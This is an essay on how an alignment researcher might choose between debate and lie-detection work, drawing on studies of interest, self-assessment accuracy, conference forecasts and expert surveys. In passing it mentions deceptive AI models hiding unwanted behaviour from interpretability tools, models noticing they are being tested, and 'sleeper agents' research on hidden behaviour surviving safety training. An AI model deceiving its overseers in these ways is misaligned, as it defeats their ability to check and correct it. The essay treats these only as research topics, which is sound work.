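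Such motivation depends on the belief. If a new result convinced her that debate was a dead end, she would lose her reason for putting up with the proofs. If she instead learned that lie detectors were a dead end, she would probably still enjoy the experiments, which might be pleasant for her but would make it easier to stay on a problem that no longer mattered.

### The argument from long hours

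Some people make a stronger case for enjoyment. They argue that becoming excellent at research takes many years of long weeks, and that hardly anybody can keep that up in work they dislike. If the best researchers produce a large share of the value, anyone who hopes to be one of them should choose work they enjoy.

The patent data partly support the claim about hours. Predicted applications peak at about 59 hours a week, so the data give no reason to work 80. The peak is uncertain because the average was 47 hours and few people worked much more than 60. Success may also lead to longer hours, since a scientist with a promising invention has more to do.

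The claim about persistence also has some support. 80,000 Hours points out that a student can push through a disliked subject for good grades, but that this is hard to sustain for 10 or 20 years. *Career Interests*, from the American workforce development centre QIC-WD, summarises the meta-analyses and describes the link between interest match and persistence as moderate.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a little more enjoyment leads to many more hours of work. The 35 extra minutes a week in the patent study would add up to about 280 hours over ten years, or roughly six working weeks. That study covered only people who already had full-time jobs in research, and those who hated the work had probably left. So it shows that small differences in enthusiasm barely affect hours, but not how much real dislike would affect them.

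It therefore seems better to treat enjoyment as a threshold. The researcher should ask whether she could see herself still working on debate in five or ten years, and ask the same about lie detection. If the answer is yes for both, the argument from long hours gives her little reason to prefer one over the other.

If she couldn't, how much good she loses depends on what she would do after giving up. Suppose, as in the earlier example of time lost to learning, that her first two years on debate produce only as much as one year at full speed. Suppose also that a full-speed year produces one unit of good in lie detection and two in debate. Ten years of lie detection produce 10 units. If she leaves debate after three years, she has done the equivalent of two full-speed years, worth 4 units.

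If she then builds lie detectors for the remaining seven years, she adds 7 units and ends with 11, slightly more than if she had never tried debate. If three years of work she hated drive her out of alignment, she ends with 4. The first total assumes that a lie-detection job will still be open and her skills will not have faded. Even so, she loses much less by giving up on a problem than by giving up on the field, so she should worry more about a job that would exhaust her than about one she might leave.

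### Forcing yourself to work on alignment

People who think alignment is extremely important sometimes ask whether they should force themselves through a machine learning PhD when they would much rather do something else, such as start a company. Their interest in the two options may differ far more than the researcher's interest in her two offers.

People who think they would dislike alignment research should check that they really do before weighing that dislike against the problem's importance. Many have never tried it, and some who assume they are unsuited to technical research find, after a few weeks on an open problem, that they don't mind it. Alignment also includes very different kinds of work, so someone who hates debugging may still enjoy proofs. They should judge their interest by the daily work. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to picture the professor in a tweed jacket and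 forget the hours of writing papers and applying for grants.

Suppose somebody has tried several kinds of alignment work and is still three standard deviations less interested in it than in the company. With a correlation of 0.24 and a spread of 0.87, they would produce about half as much in alignment as they would with equal interest. Other things being equal, alignment would still be the better choice if it mattered more than twice as much as the company.

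That is probably too optimistic, because studies of people in jobs include few who dislike their work so strongly. A doctorate also takes years, so they have plenty of time to drop out. If they have an even chance of leaving with almost nothing to show for it, their expected output falls to about a quarter, and alignment would have to matter roughly four times as much as the company to justify forcing themselves to do it.

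## Judging your own fit and how far to trust the judgement

The researcher with two offers expects to be much better at lie detection than at debate. How much weight this belief deserves depends on how well people judge their own abilities. Psychologists have compared self-ratings with measured performance in thousands of studies. More recently, researchers have asked authors at two large machine learning conferences to judge their own papers.

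### How well people rate their own abilities

In 1982, Mabe and West pooled 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and measures of their performance. Zell and Krizan's *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, including that one, and also found an average of 0.29. More recently, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), which covers 36,833 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between self-rated and tested intelligence, and *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* found one of 0.32 between estimated and actual performance.

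A correlation of 0.29 is weak. If self-ratings and ability both follow bell curves, someone whose self-rating is higher than 90% of people's is typically at about the 64th percentile of ability and has a 35% chance of being below the median. Someone whose self-rating is lower than 90% of people's is typically at about the 36th percentile.

The average hides some variation, which Zell and Krizan broke down by the type of task and question.

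| What varied | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Field | foreign languages: 0.63 | reading nonverbal signals: 0.09 |
| Complexity of the task | low: 0.32 | high: 0.20 |
| Familiarity of the task | familiar: 0.32 | unfamiliar: 0.26 |
| Question asked | about a specific skill: 0.28 | about ability in general: 0.18 |
| Measure of performance | objective test: 0.30 | somebody's opinion: 0.22 |
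| Time of the self-rating | after the task: 0.29 | before the task: 0.27 |

Each figure in the last five rows rests on only two to seven meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not formally test the differences. They attribute the large gap in the first row to feedback. Language learners constantly find out whether they used a word correctly, but people who guess that somebody is lying rarely learn whether they were right.

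The last row suggests that doing a task teaches people little about how good they are at it. Unless an expert checks her work, the researcher could spend a month on debate proofs and learn hardly anything about her ability. On lie detection, she can test a classifier on new examples and get a score the same day. Her opinion of her experimental work therefore probably deserves more trust than her opinion of her proofs.

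Both alignment problems are complex, and at least one is unfamiliar to her, so the accuracy of her unaided judgement may be nearer 0.2 than 0.3. She should at least ask herself narrow questions, such as "Can I prove a bound of this kind in a month?" rather than "Am I good at theory?"

Comparing herself with particular people might also help. According to *Self-evaluations in adult education and training*, Mabe and West recommended instructions that stress comparison with others rather than vague labels such as "above average". But *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that the type of rating scale made no significant difference to accuracy, at least for intelligence.

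Enjoyment can distort self-ratings too. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were more closely related to their motivation and satisfaction than to what they had learned. If the researcher enjoys experiments, she may overrate her skill at them.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

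In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who do worst on a test tend to overestimate themselves the most. They argued that doing a task well and recognising good work often require the same knowledge. A beginner who can't construct a valid proof may also be unable to see that her proof is invalid. Both psychologists continued to study this lack of self-insight in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008).

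Much of the pattern could also be regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Suppose everyone judges themselves equally badly, with a correlation of 0.29 between self-rating and score. The bottom quarter on the test average about the 12th percentile, but they would rate themselves at about the 40th on average. The top quarter average about the 88th percentile and would rate themselves at about the 60th.

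If everyone also rates themselves 15 percentile points higher, these self-ratings become 55 and 75. The worst performers then overestimate themselves by more than 40 points, while the best still underestimate themselves, even though everyone in this example has the same insight.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a closer look at people's errors. Self-ratings should follow test scores less closely among weak performers than among strong ones if weak performers have less insight, and equally closely if regression is the full explanation.

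The practical advice is much the same either way. Because of regression to the mean, everyone should move their self-rating towards the average. If weak performers also have less insight into their own ability, the researcher's judgement is least reliable on the problem she is worse at, which is probably debate, so she should get most of her outside evidence about her fit for that problem.

### Forecasts by machine learning authors

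Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. Shortly after the submission deadline, they asked authors to estimate each of their papers' chance of acceptance. They noted in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

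The median author forecast a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. More than 5% of forecasts put the chance at 100%. Forecasts of up to 35% matched the results quite well, but above that level the acceptance rate did not rise with the forecast. A paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author gave it 50%.

Rastogi and colleagues measured the errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to oversee other reviewers scored 0.33 on average, and authors invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. Both groups would have done better by forecasting the 25% acceptance rate for every paper, which would have scored about 0.19.

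Part of this error comes from inconsistent reviewing. NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. This makes it hard to predict which papers will be accepted, but it doesn't explain why authors expected nearly three times as many acceptances as they got. Some authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the survey promised confidentiality. The survey received only about 27% of the possible responses, and the people who answered may have been unusually hopeful.

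### Rankings by the same kind of author

Authors do better when they compare their own papers with one another. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors at another large machine learning conference to rank their submissions by quality, and 1,342 authors with several papers did so. The conference accepted about 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest.

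The authors also estimated the chance that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one. They put it at 36.6% on average, and it happened to 42.2% of them. They were overconfident about their rankings by only about 6 percentage points, whereas the typical forecast at NeurIPS was too high by 44 points.

An author who thinks all their papers are twice as good as they are will still rank them correctly, since the error is the same for each paper. The researcher's choice works similarly, because it depends on the ratio between her output on lie detection and on debate. If she overestimates both by a factor of three, the ratio stays the same. She gets it wrong only if she overestimates one more than the other, for instance because she has never seen how debate theorists fail.

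A follow-up paper, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the rankings predicted citations by counting citations to 1,527 of the ranked papers over 16 months.

| Citations | Accepted, ranked highest | Accepted, ranked lowest | Rejected, ranked highest | Rejected, ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Median | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
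| 75th percentile | 21 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Most-cited paper | 979 | 331 | 253 | 205 |

On average, an author's favourite paper received about twice as many citations as their least favourite. The medians are much closer, so most of the difference comes from a few very successful papers. Leaving out the one with 979 citations lowers the average for accepted favourites to about 24.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. This suggests that authors have some idea of which of their papers could become a major success, although the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first, and a paper with several authors has several chances to be ranked first. If most of the value of research comes from a few successes, the average is a better guide than the median to what this knowledge is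 worth.

The paper also presents the rankings as a better predictor of citations than review scores. Among accepted papers, the gap in average citations was 13.5 when Su and colleagues grouped papers by the author's ranking and 7.9 when they grouped them by final review score. Only the first gap was statistically significant. This is suggestive, but a significant result and a non-significant one can easily differ by chance, so a direct test of the difference between the two gaps would be more convincing.

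Authors may also have helped their predictions come true by promoting the papers they liked best. Su and colleagues excluded self-citations and found the same pattern. They also point out that the favourites were already ahead in the first two months after the conference opened, before publicity there could have produced many citations. But authors had posted more than half of the papers online before they received reviews, so they could have started promoting their favourites months earlier.

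If judgements and outcomes follow bell curves, with citations on a logarithmic scale, the review scores and the median citations both correspond to a forecast accuracy, r, of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This is close to the usual correlation for self-rated ability. Ranking therefore seems to remove most of the bias without making the judgement much more precise. Review scores and citations are noisy measures of quality, so authors may judge quality somewhat better than these figures suggest.

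### Why future projects are harder to rank

An author ranking finished papers already knows whether the experiments worked. Someone choosing between two research problems also has to predict whether the experiments will work, usually for projects she has not yet designed. She is looking several years ahead, while the citation study covered 16 months.

The rankings also leave out abandoned projects, because researchers only submit work that has at least partly succeeded. For someone choosing a problem, the chance that a debate project produces nothing may matter more than the quality of the paper it would produce if it succeeded.

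Most authors also rank papers in areas they know, but a researcher judging their own fit has to compare familiar work with unfamiliar work. Any bias may differ between the two.

Even people who know the work very well disagree about how to rank it. When two co-authors at NeurIPS ranked the same pair of joint papers, they ordered them differently 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, its decisions conflicted with the author's ranking 34% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that it may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible, to rank papers objectively.

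In one respect, a researcher judging her own fit has an easier task than people ranking two papers by the same author. The papers may be almost equally good, which would explain why people can't agree on their order. The researcher's output on proofs and on experiments could differ by a factor of three, and a rough judgement is often enough to detect a difference of that size.

### Judgements by other people

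Other people's impressions of you are not obviously more accurate than your own. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* summarises research in which peers' estimates of a person's intelligence correlated with test scores at 0.22 to 0.27, and strangers' estimates at about 0.3, both close to the figure for self-ratings.

More systematic methods do somewhat better. 80,000 Hours takes its table of hiring tests from the 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues, which made smaller statistical corrections than earlier reviews. No method in the table has a correlation with job performance above 0.42. An older 80,000 Hours article, based on one of the earlier reviews, gave correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 for the best predictors.

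| Method | Correlation with job performance | What the researcher could do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | ask experienced researchers to rate her on a fixed list of traits the work needs |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | work through exam questions on each problem's background |
| Biographical data | 0.38 | compare her record with the records of people who later did well |
| Work sample | 0.33 | do a short project and have a specialist grade it |
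| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | (little help, since her score is the same for both problems) |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | have an informal chat with each team |

The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 suggests that how people ask matters a great deal. In a structured interview, the interviewer decides beforehand what the job requires and asks every candidate about it. After an informal chat, the interviewer relies on an overall impression, which charm or a shared interest can easily influence.

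These figures have limits as a guide to research careers. They come from employment in general, and 80,000 Hours warns that they cover performance only over the next couple of years, and longer forecasts are probably worse. They are also lower than they would be for the general public because job applicants are a selected group, but trained researchers choosing between two problems are a selected group too.

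The larger difficulty is that hiring tests compare several people for one job, while the researcher is choosing between two jobs for herself. A test can predict performance well because it measures general ability, but hers is the same in both jobs, so measuring it doesn't help her choose. This clearly applies to cognitive ability tests. Work samples and knowledge tests can be specific to a problem, so the table may understate their usefulness to her. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these methods predicts how much one person's output would differ between two problems.

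Employers make many mistakes even with these tools. 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that reviewed 20,000 placements and found that about 40% of senior hires had left within 18 months. Some may have left for reasons other than poor performance, but the figure suggests that a job offer is far from proof of good fit.

### A procedure for estimating fit

80,000 Hours recommends starting by comparing a person's record in similar work with other people's. For example, if half of a graduate class goes on to academia, a student in the top quarter of the class could expect to be in the top half of academics. This assumes that the top half of the class continues and that class rank predicts research performance perfectly. Since a good rank is partly luck, the student should expect to do slightly worse.

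It makes sense for a researcher choosing between two problems to estimate directly how many times more productive she would be on one than on the other, leaving aside how much each problem matters. Suppose she wants to estimate this ratio for lie detection over debate. All the numbers below are invented.

She first asks each group how people like her have done, counting everyone who joined in the last few years with an experimental background and little recent mathematics, including those who left. If she only heard about the people who stayed, both jobs would look easier than they are. Suppose people like her produced 1.2 times as much as a typical competent researcher on lie detection and 0.75 times as much on debate, a ratio of 1.6.

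Next she tries some small tasks from each field, has specialists grade her work, and compares her speed with that of other newcomers. At her present speed, she would be four times as productive on lie detection as on proofs. But she is improving faster at proofs, and 80,000 Hours suggests a person's rate of improvement probably predicts long-term success better than their current level. Since she would stay in the job for about five years, she lowers the ratio from 4 to 3.

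She then asks other people, each separately, how many times more productive she would be on one problem than on the other. 80,000 Hours advises averaging at least five opinions, preferably including some from people who have hired for this kind of work. Asking for a comparison limits the harm from an adviser who is too kind about her work in general, because the same kindness applies to both problems.

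Advisers' own interests can also bias their advice. ICML began to use authors' rankings of their own papers in its decisions in 2026, and *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) discusses the worry that authors will now favour papers they are first author on, or papers by students about to graduate. The leader of the lie-detection group may similarly overrate the researcher's fit because the group needs another engineer.

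Suppose her five advisers say 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The appropriate average for ratios is the geometric mean, so she takes the fifth root of the product of these numbers, which is about 2.4.

Asking more people improves accuracy only up to a point, because advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If each adviser's accuracy is 0.3 and their opinions correlate with one another at 0.5, the average of five opinions has an accuracy of about 0.39. With an unlimited number of such advisers, the average would reach only 0.42. A sixth opinion adds little unless it comes from someone with different information, such as a former student who has watched her struggle with a proof.

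Finally, she combines the estimates. The geometric mean of 3 (from her own results) and 2.4 (from her advisers) is about 2.7. She then shrinks this towards the 1.6 for comparable people. If the accuracy of her combined evidence is 0.4, and estimates like hers vary about as much between people as the true ratios do, she should move 0.4 of the way from 1.6 to 2.7 on a logarithmic scale:

1.6 × (2.7 ÷ 1.6)^0.4 ≈ 2.0

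| Estimate | Lie-detection output ÷ debate output |
|---|---|
| Comparable people | 1.6 |
| Her own results, at present speed | 4 |
| Her own results, allowing for improvement | 3 |
| Five outside opinions | 2.4 |
| Her own results and the opinions combined | 2.7 |
| After shrinkage towards comparable people | 2.0 |

The estimate shrinks towards 1.6 rather than 1 because people with her background tend to be better at lie detection. Shrinking it all the way to 1, or equal fit, would ignore that evidence.

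The final ratio depends more on the figure for comparable people than on the amount of shrinkage. It would be about 1.9 if the accuracy were 0.3 and about 2.1 if the accuracy were 0.5. If the figure for comparable people were 1.2 instead of 1.6, the ratio would be about 1.7. So she should probably spend more time looking for people like herself than collecting further opinions about her talent. Anyone with her background who took a job in debate was probably better at mathematics than she is, which makes 1.6 a little low.

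The answer is still very uncertain. If the logarithm of the true ratio varies among comparable people with a spread of 0.5, her own ratio has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.2 and 3.1. It has a roughly even chance of being above 2, the level she needs if debate is twice as important.

### Underconfidence

Most of the evidence above comes from people who overestimated themselves, but shrinkage works in both directions. Someone who thinks she is much worse than her peers should usually raise her estimate.

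The conference data can't show how common underconfidence is, because people who doubted themselves too much never submitted a paper. Zell and Krizan cite research in which people with deflated views of their ability avoided careers they might have succeeded in. Underconfidence can last longer than overconfidence because people discover either error by trying the work, and someone who wrongly thinks she can't prove theorems may never try.

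It is unclear whether women are more prone to underconfidence than men. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* cites a study in which women underestimated their own IQ by more than six points. *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence* quotes a researcher who thought there were too few good studies to say whether men overestimate themselves, women underestimate themselves, or both. At NeurIPS, both women and men overestimated their chances of acceptance. Women's forecasts were slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.44 compared with 0.40 for men.

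The evidence about people entering alignment research is mostly anecdotal. Some say newcomers are told that only people with exceptional mathematical talent can contribute, while others in the field doubt that this message is common. Anyone who tells a particular person that they lack the talent to contribute is claiming to forecast research success very accurately. Hiring tests correlate with job performance at 0.42 at best, so few people can make such an accurate forecast about a newcomer.

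In a milder version of the argument, 20% of alignment researchers produce 80% of the value, so any newcomer is probably in the other 80%. These numbers seem too extreme for trained researchers. With a spread of 0.6 to 0.9, the range suggested earlier, the top fifth produce about 40% to 52% of the output. Most people are outside the top fifth on every problem, so this gives no reason to choose one problem over another.

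Underconfidence affects the choice of problem when it is confined to one kind of work. The researcher may feel sure of her programming but underrate her mathematics because of one bad exam. Her ratio would then favour lie detection too much. The graded tasks in the procedure are the best protection against this because they replace an old impression with a recent result.

She should also not read much into a single rejection. According to Su and colleagues, the NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some authors seem able to separate the decision from the content of the reviews. In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, over 30% of the responses about rejected papers came from authors who thought more highly of their paper after reading the reviews. If a conference rejects her first debate paper, the reviewers'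 comments on her proofs will be better evidence of her fit than the decision.

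## Estimating how much alignment problems differ in importance

The researcher estimates that she would be about twice as productive on lie detection as on debate, so her choice depends heavily on her belief that debate matters about twice as much. Nobody can check that belief against outcome data, because that would require knowing how much a year of work on each problem had lowered the risk from advanced AI. Nobody can observe this, and the systems that most worry researchers may not exist yet. Instead, people use rough models, surveys, arguments about what the field lacks, and analogies with other fields.

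### Rough models of impact

*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023) lists the tests that Dane Sherburn used as a scholar on SERI-MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The first is whether he can tell himself a believable story of how the project would make an AI catastrophe less likely. A numerical model would be better, with the reduction in risk measured in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe.

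The researcher can easily tell a believable story about why either problem matters. Developers may one day need debate to supervise systems they can't check themselves, and a good lie detector might stop them from releasing a deceptive model.

A numerical model makes her commit to more, but its errors multiply. Suppose the model multiplies three guesses: how much risk the problem accounts for, how much of that risk research could remove, and how much of the research one person would add. If each guess has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, and the errors are independent, the product has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of about 7. The ratio between two such products has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of about 15 of the true ratio. If debate were twice as important as lie detection, the models would still rank lie detection higher about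 40% of the time.

An error about the total risk from AI affects both products equally, so she should estimate the ratio directly, as she did for fit.

### Surveys of researchers

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 lines of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

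- importance: solving the core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage;
- tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 lines of research that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows a selection, with the number of ratings in brackets.

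| Line of research | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow (1st) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.4 |
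| Auditing and filtering training data (38th) | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) | 14.0 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.9 |
| Analysing how training finds its solutions (76th) | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.7 |

The top score is about 1.5 times the middle one and 4.6 times the lowest. Respondents rated how much they agreed with a statement, so these ratios don't estimate how many times more good the work would do. Someone could strongly agree with the statement for two problems and still think one matters a hundred times more than the other.

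The ratio therefore depends on how large a difference in promise each point represents. In 80,000 Hours' scoring framework, every two points represent a factor of ten. If the survey's points worked that way, the top line of research would be about 7.5 times as promising as the middle one. Interpretability methods, the survey's closest entry to lie detection apart from evaluating deception, would be about 2.4 times as promising as debate, though their published score is only 1.2 times as high.

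Lie detection ranks higher on either reading, which counts against the researcher's belief. However, most of the difference comes from tractability. A two-year horizon puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, but she may stay in the job for five years. Debate and interpretability methods are almost equally important.

The ranking is also fragile near the top. Only three people rated the importance of the winning entry, and all three gave it 5. A fourth rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth place.

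Disagreement between respondents is often larger than the gaps between entries. The highest average importance rating was 5 and the median was 4. For feature and circuit analysis, which is part of mechanistic interpretability, the seven importance ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. An even split between ratings of 1 and 5 would have given about 2. Respondents agreed much more closely about detecting hidden capabilities, where sixteen ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6.

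The averages also come from different sets of respondents, because O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only the areas they knew well. Many of the ratings for debate therefore probably came from its supporters, and many of those for interpretability from researchers who work on it. This bias can't be checked because the survey was anonymous.

An earlier survey produced a similar ranking. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found various approaches. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work. They also predicted one another's preferences accurately.

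Yet the same people generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed and that existing work covered the plausible approaches poorly. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. Their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches and so has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation would also fit the 2025 results. The two surveys may agree partly because the respondents to both are biased towards work that shows results soon.

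A 2026 poll is more directly relevant to lie detection. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. On an online forum, 84% of voters agreed. A panel of 14 researchers was more divided, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the forum voters are right, lie detectors that read a model's internal state could fail on the deceptive systems for which they are most needed.

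The panel was even more divided on whether preventing vast amounts of suffering is a better use of extra effort than preventing existential catastrophe. The standard deviation was 3.2, about what you would get from answers spread evenly over the whole scale. CaML accepts that its panel was unusually concerned with suffering and non-human welfare, so these figures are weak evidence of the average view in the field. They do show that people who have thought about AI risk for years can disagree about the goal of the work.

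### Following results or reasoning back from the problem

Researchers also disagree about how to find an important project. Ethan Perez describes two approaches in *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview he gave while working at the AI company Anthropic. Working top-down, he chooses a problem and then looks for a way to make progress on it. Working bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work, develops it further, and thinks during the project or afterwards about how it could be used.

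For example, he once wondered whether a language model could tell that someone was testing it, so he asked one some questions. He knew other people considered the subject important, but he hadn't ranked it against the alternatives. After about a day of such experiments, he writes up the results and asks colleagues whether the direction is worth continuing.

Perez thinks this works because people have discussed many areas of alignment for a long time without turning the ideas into experiments. Each new generation of models also brings abilities that nobody has explored, so there are many easy discoveries left.

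Critics reply that the method tends to produce mediocre projects. A quick experiment on a popular subject will probably lead to a paper, but somebody else would probably have run it soon anyway. These critics would rather start from the central difficulty of alignment and work out what a solution requires. A defender can answer that some existing lines of work are promising but so understaffed that one fast researcher might double the amount of good work on them.

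The main question is whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. Suppose a useful result is worth 2 units of good for every year the field gets it sooner. If a researcher finishes a lie-detection experiment six months before another group would have, she adds 1 unit. A debate theorem that nobody else would prove for five years is worth 10 units, but if she has a 15% chance of proving it, her expected contribution is 1.5. If her chance is below 10%, the experiment is the better choice. No survey provides these numbers, and people with different views of the field will estimate them differently.

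The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Perez uses both approaches. He thinks the bottom-up one is less suited to conceptual work, and to junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether their direction makes sense. His collaborator Evan Hubinger spent about a week just thinking about what kind of flawed model would be worth building before they began the project that became "sleeper agents", on hidden behaviour that survives safety training. Perez has also become more interested in working top-down because developers need to solve some safety problems before they build more capable systems.

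Before she uses her advisers' rankings, the researcher should find out whether they think the field lacks experiments or ideas. Those who think it lacks experiments will tend to favour lie detection, and those who think it lacks ideas will tend to favour debate, even if they agree about the prospects of both.

### The analogy with global health

*The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares estimates of how much 108 health programmes in developing countries achieved for the same money, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A DALY is roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The programmes prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best therefore prevented about 60 times as many as the median and 15,000 times as many as the worst.

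Ord accepts that the true differences may be smaller. But even if the best programme were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150. He also accepts that different reasonable assumptions could change the DALY by a factor of two, but argues that a crude measure is good enough when the options differ by a factor of a hundred.

80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The table gives some of its results, with the spread converted to natural logarithms to allow comparison with the 0.87 for physicists' citations.

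| Programmes compared | Best 2.5%, compared with the average | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (the data Ord used) | 11 times | 2.2 |
| Public health in the UK | 15 times | 2.6 |
| Social programmes in the US | 16 times | 1.6 |
| Criminal justice programmes in the US | 3 times | 1.2 |
| Ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 8 times | 1.4 |

The two American rows leave out programmes that did harm. The criminal justice programmes are a subset of the social programmes, and they differ much less from one another. Alignment problems are also a narrow set of options, so they may differ less than health programmes do.

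These measured differences overstate what somebody could gain by choosing carefully, because the programmes at the top of a list are usually there partly through errors in their favour. For example, the original data put insecticide-treated bed nets at 90 DALYs prevented per $1,000. By 2022, estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6, although some of the fall happened because other donors had already funded the best opportunities.

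After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable solutions within a cause are really about 3 to 10 times as good as the average one. For a log-normal distribution, that implies a spread of between 0.5 and 1.3. If you pick two options at random from such a distribution, the ratio of the better to the worse has a median of

e^(0.95 × spread)

which is between 1.6 and 3.4. A twofold difference between debate and lie detection would then be quite ordinary.

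The analogy has serious weaknesses, however:

- Health programmes share a unit of benefit, and alignment has no equivalent of the DALY. Ord's defence of crude measures doesn't help someone who has no measure at all.
- Charities hand out bed nets again and again, so errors in the estimates eventually come to light. Researchers solve a problem once, if at all.
- The data mostly leave out research, because its effects are hard to measure. 80,000 Hours guesses that including such options would increase the differences by another factor of 2 to 10, but admits that this rests on impressions.
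- The benefits of health programmes roughly add up, while alignment problems can depend on one another. A lie detector could help to judge a debate, so progress on one problem may raise or lower the value of work on the other.

The first two make it harder to tell which alignment problem is better to work on, whatever the true differences are. The third suggests that the differences could be larger than those in the table. So the analogy makes it plausible that some alignment problems matter several times more than others, but it doesn't help identify which ones.

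### How uncertainty narrows the gap

A large difference in importance is of limited use to someone who doesn't know its direction. Suppose there is a 55% chance that problem A is a million times as important as problem B, and a 45% chance that B is a million times as important as A. Let the better problem be worth V in either case, so that the worse one is worth V/1,000,000. Then

expected value of A = 0.55V + 0.45V/1,000,000 ≈ 0.55V

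expected value of B = 0.45V + 0.55V/1,000,000 ≈ 0.45V

The ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2. This is one reply to the argument that astronomical differences in importance make fit irrelevant. More generally, if A is k times as important with probability p, and B is k times as important otherwise, the ratio of expected values is

(pk + 1 − p) ÷ ((1 − p)k + p)

| Confidence that A is better | Better problem matters 2 times as much | 10 times | 1,000,000 times |
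|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.1 | 99 |

If a researcher has confidence p that one problem is more important than another, the ratio of the two problems' expected importance cannot exceed p ÷ (1 − p). At 55% confidence that limit is about 1.2, so it hardly matters whether the true difference is tenfold or a millionfold.

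The researcher needs to be clear about what her factor of two means. If she is 70% sure that debate is the more important problem, and thinks the more important problem matters twice as much as the other, then debate's expected importance is only about 1.3 times the other's. If she has the same confidence but thinks the more important problem matters ten times as much, the ratio is about 2, and she can use her original figure.

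All of this assumes that the better problem is worth the same amount, V, whether that is A or B. The same probabilities give very different results under other assumptions. If B were worth 1 unit in both cases, A would be worth either a million units or a millionth of a unit, and its expected value would be about 550,000 times that of B. If A were worth 1 unit in both cases, B's expected value would be about 450,000 times that of A.

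Holding the value of the better problem constant seems reasonable when solving either problem would serve the same goal. If one of them is the main obstacle to building safe AI systems, and a researcher is unsure which, removing that obstacle is worth about the same either way.

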